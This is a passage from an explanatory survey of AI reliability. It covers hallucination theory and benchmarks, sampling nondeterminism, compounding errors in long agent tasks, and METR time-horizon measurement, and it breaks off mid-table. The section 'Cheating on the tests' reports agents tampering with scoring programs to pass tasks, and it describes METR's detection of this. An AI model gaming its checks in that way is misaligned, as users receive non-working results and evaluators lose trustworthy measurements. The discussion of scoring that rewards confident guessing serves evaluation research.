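People who see no barrier to further progress expect the acceleration to continue and perhaps compound. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Thezvi thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or new obstacles may appear. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

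These forecasts assume that faster progress on measurable tasks will keep speeding up AI research as a whole. Research also involves choosing which questions to pursue and recognising when a result is misleading, which is close to the judgment that AI systems lacked in METR's newer tests. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, though there were some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own. If people are still needed to choose questions and spot misleading results, their time will increasingly limit the pace of research as everything else gets faster.

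Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, accepts that language models have become very useful but doesn't think improving them will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't acquire a good enough model of the physical world and can't plan by working out the consequences of its actions. He wants to train systems largely on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf. He left Meta to start a company that builds such "world models".

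Higher scores on coding and mathematics do little to settle this disagreement, because LeCun's doubts concern other abilities. The scores are evidence against predictions that language models would soon stop improving at such work. LeCun's view would be much weaker if language models learned unfamiliar practical tasks about as quickly as people do. The case for a new architecture would be much stronger if a world model outperformed language models on tasks that both could attempt. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly overlaps with LeCun's, but a better way of training language models might fix the problem without replacing them.

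## Why models still give wrong answers with confidence

Language models now score higher on hard tests, but they still state false things as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

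Kalai and his three co-authors, two of whom also worked at OpenAI, argue that pre-training makes some false statements likely and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Nature published a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

### How pre-training produces false statements

Models repeat some falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they would make mistakes even if all of that text were true. They reason that generating valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because anyone can turn a generator into a judge by accepting the statements it gives a high enough probability.

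To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They imagine testing the model on a mixture, half of it true text and half of it random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that it misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often true text does.

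Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. Every probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all the dates, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is 0 because no date passes the threshold. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would actually name a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

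A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would predict text badly, because real text usually gives a date where one is called for. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ, a measure of the model's miscalibration, is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Pre-training therefore pushes δ towards zero, which makes factual errors hard to avoid.

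### Facts that appear only once

The theory predicts few errors where text follows a pattern, as in spelling, and many on facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as birthdays. For such facts, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

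The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If someone records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many don't appear at all. A model may correctly reproduce facts that appeared once and still give wrong answers about those that never appeared.

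The full formula subtracts further terms, which matter when there is little data. If 20% of the facts appear only once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% for a million training examples about birthdays and 18% for 100 million. By contrast, almost every country's capital appears many times, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Some errors come from how models process text rather than from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Models receive words as tokens, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

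### Objections and tests

The theorem covers base models, but people use models that have been through post-training. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only from a database and a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem explains how the errors start but can't predict how many a finished product will make.

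Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the source documents. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a fact that Wikipedia lacks. The newer version separates valid statements from errors but takes that division as given.

The theory doesn't easily explain why models often invent book and article references. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear several times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any error that missing facts can't explain can be blamed on a poor model. Kalai and colleagues also say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm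 the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests give it no reason to. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × c points from answering. This is above zero only when

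p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected points from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving a question blank. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model has the higher accuracy, 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, however, its 36 mistakes reduce its score to 28, while the first model still scores 60.

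Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. This kind of scoring rewards guessing. Among OpenAI's models, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, because it answered almost everything, but over three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive to guess during training.

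This shows that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the models' guessing is caused by the tests. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess, so the tests can't be the whole explanation.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best current evidence on guessing comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

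The benchmark's hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions)

The rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully right one. This differs from the share of all questions the model gets wrong and from the share of its answers that are false. A separate score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

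The table below includes figures calculated from published ones using these definitions. The first four rows date from November 2025, and the last comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026. Rounding could shift the calculated figures by a few points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
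|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it declines most questions, but the answers it does give are the most likely to be wrong. Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it gives fewer wrong answers and nearly twice as many right ones.

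The rate can rise even when a model has only improved. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong, and leaves 30 blank. Its rate is 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. Its successor also gets 30 wrong but correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model left blank, so its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

### Whether newer and larger models do better

Newer models answer many more questions correctly. In November 2025, the highest accuracy among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested was 39%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's accuracy ranking at 57%, and by September Fable 5.1 had reached 67%. The best index score rose from 4.8 to 44, which GPT-6 Astra achieved.

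Models have improved less evenly at admitting ignorance. According to the benchmark's June figures, quoted in the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), the hallucination rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. The lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

Google's newest models are better evidence that a capable model can refrain from guessing. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test without the questions that had become too easy, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1, with a score of 46, got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Fable is the better choice if wrong answers carry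 no penalty. If each wrong answer cancels out three right ones, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2, though either might answer differently if told about the higher penalty.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently hallucinate less. The blog post attributes the high hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to their size. But its own figures include a rate of 48% for Fable 5, which it describes as one of the biggest models in the world. How a developer trains a model probably matters more than its size.

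These rates shouldn't be applied to everyday use. The benchmark uses questions selected to be difficult for leading models, and excludes the search tools that many products have. The questions are all in English, and GPT-5 wrote them, which could favour related models.

### Why the same request gets different answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays partly because of sampling, the random choice of each token. A setting called temperature, T, changes each token's probability by raising it to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always picks the likelier token.

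Even at a temperature of zero, a model's output can vary. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each step rounds down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Chips split a model's long sums differently depending on the size of the job. Providers usually process customers' requests in batches, so the order of additions for one request may depend on how many others are in its batch.

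The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same every time, but this usually makes the model somewhat slower.

Fixing the order would make a model's answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct. DeepSeek-V3 would give the same wrong birthday every time, and the user would lose the useful warning that comes from seeing its answers vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

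Rewording a request can also change the answer, because the model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens it receives. Two phrasings may mean the same thing to a person but resemble different parts of the training text. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse" among the known causes of error. A model with this problem learns "A is B" from its training text but not "B is A", so it may correctly answer a question that starts from A and get one that starts from B wrong.

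Instructions can also affect accuracy. In the Nature study, telling models to always make their best guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 37% to 46%, but barely changed the other three models' scores. Without this instruction, Opus had left many questions unanswered, including some it could get right.

### Search and citation

With retrieval, the scaffold searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. This is the natural remedy for facts that were rare or missing in training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination, but they don't say by how much. They also note that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful, and that searching may not help with a miscalculation.

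Search also depends on what the model already knows. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand the terms and abbreviations in a question to search for them efficiently. Citations let readers check a claim, but only if they open the source, and lawyers have filed invented citations in court. Retrieval doesn't require a model to withhold answers, so its main drawbacks are the extra time and computation it takes and the effort readers spend checking sources.

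### Withholding doubtful answers

A model can also check its own answers for consistency. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Unanswered, before and after |
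|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

For every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The other three models lost even fewer right answers for each wrong one they avoided. But the check needs three model calls instead of one, and it misses any mistake that the model makes the same way twice. All four models would also drop in an ordinary accuracy ranking.

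Stating the penalty in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, takes less computation. When the prompt described a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer, net scores rose even without the consistency check, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, and from 43 to only 46 for Gemini. Combining the stated penalty with the check gave the best results for all four models. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three or nine points and no check, every model still scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing.

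These experiments changed only the prompts, not the training. The evidence for training models to abstain is less direct, because it comes mostly from comparing finished products that differ in many ways. One encouraging case is GPT-5-mini, which became more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt stated that guessing carried no penalty, so its usual caution hadn't reduced what it knew. Teaching a model the missing facts may be riskier. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

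Some rankings have begun to penalise confident errors. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had included AA-Omniscience in its main index of model intelligence. Its newer version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little damage, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. Users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so in practice the developer chooses the level of caution for most of them.

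## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that fixes a program or writes a report may take hundreds of steps, most of which build on earlier ones. One mistake near the start can spoil everything after it, so a model that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks.

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step makes the whole task fail. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

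| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p). A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can complete tasks ten times as long at the same rate of success. Its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, so someone who sees only that score might conclude that progress had stopped.

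Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To test whether models could carry out a long task, separately from whether they could plan it, they supplied the plan and all the facts. The model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when a smaller model was almost perfect on the first turn.

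The formula p^n is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. A task of 100 steps then succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. But the agent needs some sign that it has gone wrong. A crash shows right away that a program has failed, but there may be no sign of a misread instruction until the customer complains. And some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

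Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more the model made. Larger models had the same problem, although reasoning before each answer largely removed it. A likely cause is that language models are trained to continue text, and in their training data, text with many errors tends to be followed by more errors.

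In a hypothetical example, an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, the same as if its error rate were always 1%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the average number of mistakes is about 2.5 instead of 1, so an agent that relies on fixing its mistakes has many more to fix.

### Ord's half-life

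Few real tasks come with a count of their steps. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord therefore measured length by the time a person would need for the task. His model gives an agent the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

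Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long, or 52 seconds.

Ord found that a model with a constant hazard rate fitted early data on AI agents fairly well. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than this model predicts, and he suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes.

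### How METR measures a time horizon

Ord's data came from METR, whose time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

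These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the particular project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the code. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, because it writes code in fewer attempts and looks fewer things up.

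METR next lets each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR gives for the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The length of the task is t, the 50% horizon is h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

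On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Since 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, the slope b satisfies 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/b), so b is about 0.58. The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. The table compares these horizons with those for a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant hazard |
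|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The two curves agree at 50% but differ almost fortyfold at 99%. Both 99% figures are estimates that depend on the choice of curve, so data of this kind can't show how long a task people could safely leave to Opus 4.5 if they needed 99% reliability.

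METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. In 1,000 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 99% fails about ten times. If faults in the tests cause ten more failures, its error rate appears to double. METR still expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are very similar.

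### How easy tasks distort the estimate

Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve fits these failures poorly. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success is penalised ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve.

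When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The fitted curve became steeper because it no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the best one used a single slope for every model. The differences between models' slopes may therefore be largely noise. This makes comparisons of two models' 80% horizons less reliable, because those horizons depend heavily on the slope.

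The Weibull curve, which comes from survival statistics, predicted about as well as METR's usual curve. It includes Ord's constant hazard as a special case but also lets the risk per minute rise or fall with task length. The curve can pass through both of Opus 4.5's points only if the risk falls. This may be because agents that get through the start of a task are past the hardest part, or because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the model.

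### Hard tasks or unlucky attempts

The results for GPT-5 support the second reading. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Under a constant hazard, every attempt at these tasks would be close to a coin toss, and six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% to 7% of the time. GPT-5's attempts all had the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks. The outcome depended mostly on which task it had, and accidental slips decided only a minority of cases.

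As with the two refund systems described earlier, a user can learn which tasks the agent predictably fails and give those to a person. Running the agent again helps only when a failure is accidental. A 50% horizon is compatible with either kind of failure.

### The trend, and how far to trust it

In January 2026 METR moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228. The first five rows below come from METR's announcement of the change. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

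| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

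The horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 on the new suite, and every 89 days from 2024. The doubling time was about 196 days when the oldest models were included. The choice of tasks considerably affects these figures. The doubling time from 2023 had been 165 days on the old suite. When METR re-estimated the models' horizons, GPT-5's rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs.

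The 80% horizon has also grown, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old suite to somewhat over an hour for Opus 4.6 on the new one, though part of that increase may come from the change of suite.

In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting software, which had mistakenly penalized steep slopes and made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The first five rows of the table predate the correction, so the growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

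The last row is by far the least certain. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, she thought this was much too low, but she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. To locate a model's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

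Only 31 tasks in the new suite take a person eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. METR used estimates for the other 26, and later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

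A few tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. The model may have trained on those tasks, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere.

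*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human timings. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed may appear shorter than it is. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were systematically off by as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

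The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and doesn't change the growth rate. The rate would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, but METR hasn't released the data needed to check this.

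On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR could still use the old method to show that a new model was very capable, but not to measure how much better it was than the last one.

### Cheating on the tests

Reward hacking can also inflate a time horizon, for instance when an agent passes a task by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. For the revised suite of January 2026, METR also dropped or repaired some tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

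Whether suspicious runs count as successes can greatly change an agent's estimated time horizon, because the fitted curves are so shallow. Suppose an agent passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, but a quarter of those passes are cheats. With a slope like Opus 4.5's, counting the cheats as successes puts the 50% horizon at 16 hours. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate to 45% and the horizon to 5.7 hours, so reclassifying 15% of the runs changes the horizon almost threefold.

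Neither treatment is obviously right, because an agent that cheated may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. For reliability, though, the run is a failure whatever the agent was capable of, because a customer who asked for working software didn't get it if the program merely passes the tests.

### Longer tasks and real work

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to raise the ceiling with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

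Time horizons are hard to measure on the open-ended tasks. The method needs a definite pass or fail for each attempt, but METR's staff had to judge whether a test designed by a model was useful to them. A person can also spend a week on a bad research idea, so time is a poor measure of difficulty here. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Earlier results had suggested that the horizon on tidy tasks overstated what agents can do elsewhere. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar exponential rates but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

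OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents succeed when working alone. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast progress, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is only about two hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

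These figures don't fit a constant hazard either. If they did, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35%. As with GPT-5, the type of task seems to matter more than the number of chances to make a mistake, though the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He writes that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. This is a strong objection to treating a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of a professional's job, a reading METR itself warns against.

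METR's times, however, come from people new to the project, which biases the comparison in the other direction. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's freelancers much longer. Some of the difference between the two horizons would then come from how task length is measured. This can't easily explain the slower growth, unless the tasks employees give agents have become harder as the agents improved.

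### A million steps without an error

Under the right conditions, errors don't have to add up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99% of moves right would have almost no chance of finishing.

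Meyerson and colleagues split the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model produced one move. Each call contained the rule for choosing moves and the current position. Leaving out the long record of earlier play protected the model from its past mistakes. They sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to get k votes ahead of the others. They also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

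If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 99% and a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 99%, and each move takes slightly more than four calls on average. With a lead of three, the chance is only about 34%. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

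This method needs a task that someone already knows how to divide into steps. The Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure, and the position of the disks is all the information needed to choose the next move. Each step also has one correct answer, so a program can count identical votes. In most office work, the steps aren't known beforehand, and two good answers may look quite different. The errors must also be independent. If the model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time in one type of position, voting until one move leads by four will choose that wrong move about 84% of the time.

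A short conventional program solves the same puzzle perfectly with very little computation, so the experiment is mainly useful for demonstrating error correction. Similar conditions occur in practice, for example when a company extracts the same few details from a million forms. By METR's definition, that isn't a long task. METR explains in its documentation that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once.

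METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system. Each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Splitting such work into isolated steps would remove the information the next step needs. An agent has to keep its history, including its mistakes, and notice for itself when a mistake has led it in the wrong direction.

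## Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A benchmark score or a time horizon averages over many attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent that finished a task today would finish it again tomorrow, or whether it would notice if it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these things separately from accuracy in a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They tested 15 models and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

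### Succeeding every time

The simplest check of reliability is to give an agent the same task several times. Yao and colleagues made this part of τ-bench, a customer service test they introduced in 2024. The agent must follow a company's written policy as it chats with a simulated airline or shop customer, looks up records and makes changes such as cancelling a booking. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

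The benchmark also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. According to the newsletter post *build for reliability*, the best models at the time completed fewer than half of the shop tasks on a single attempt and fewer than a quarter on all eight attempts.

The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from those an agent made, that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* takes this as the chance that eight users in a row would be satisfied. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimate is correct on average over many tasks, but very noisy for a single task with ten attempts.

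Two agents can have the same accuracy and differ greatly on this measure, like the two refund systems described earlier. Suppose each agent succeeds on 80% of its runs over ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
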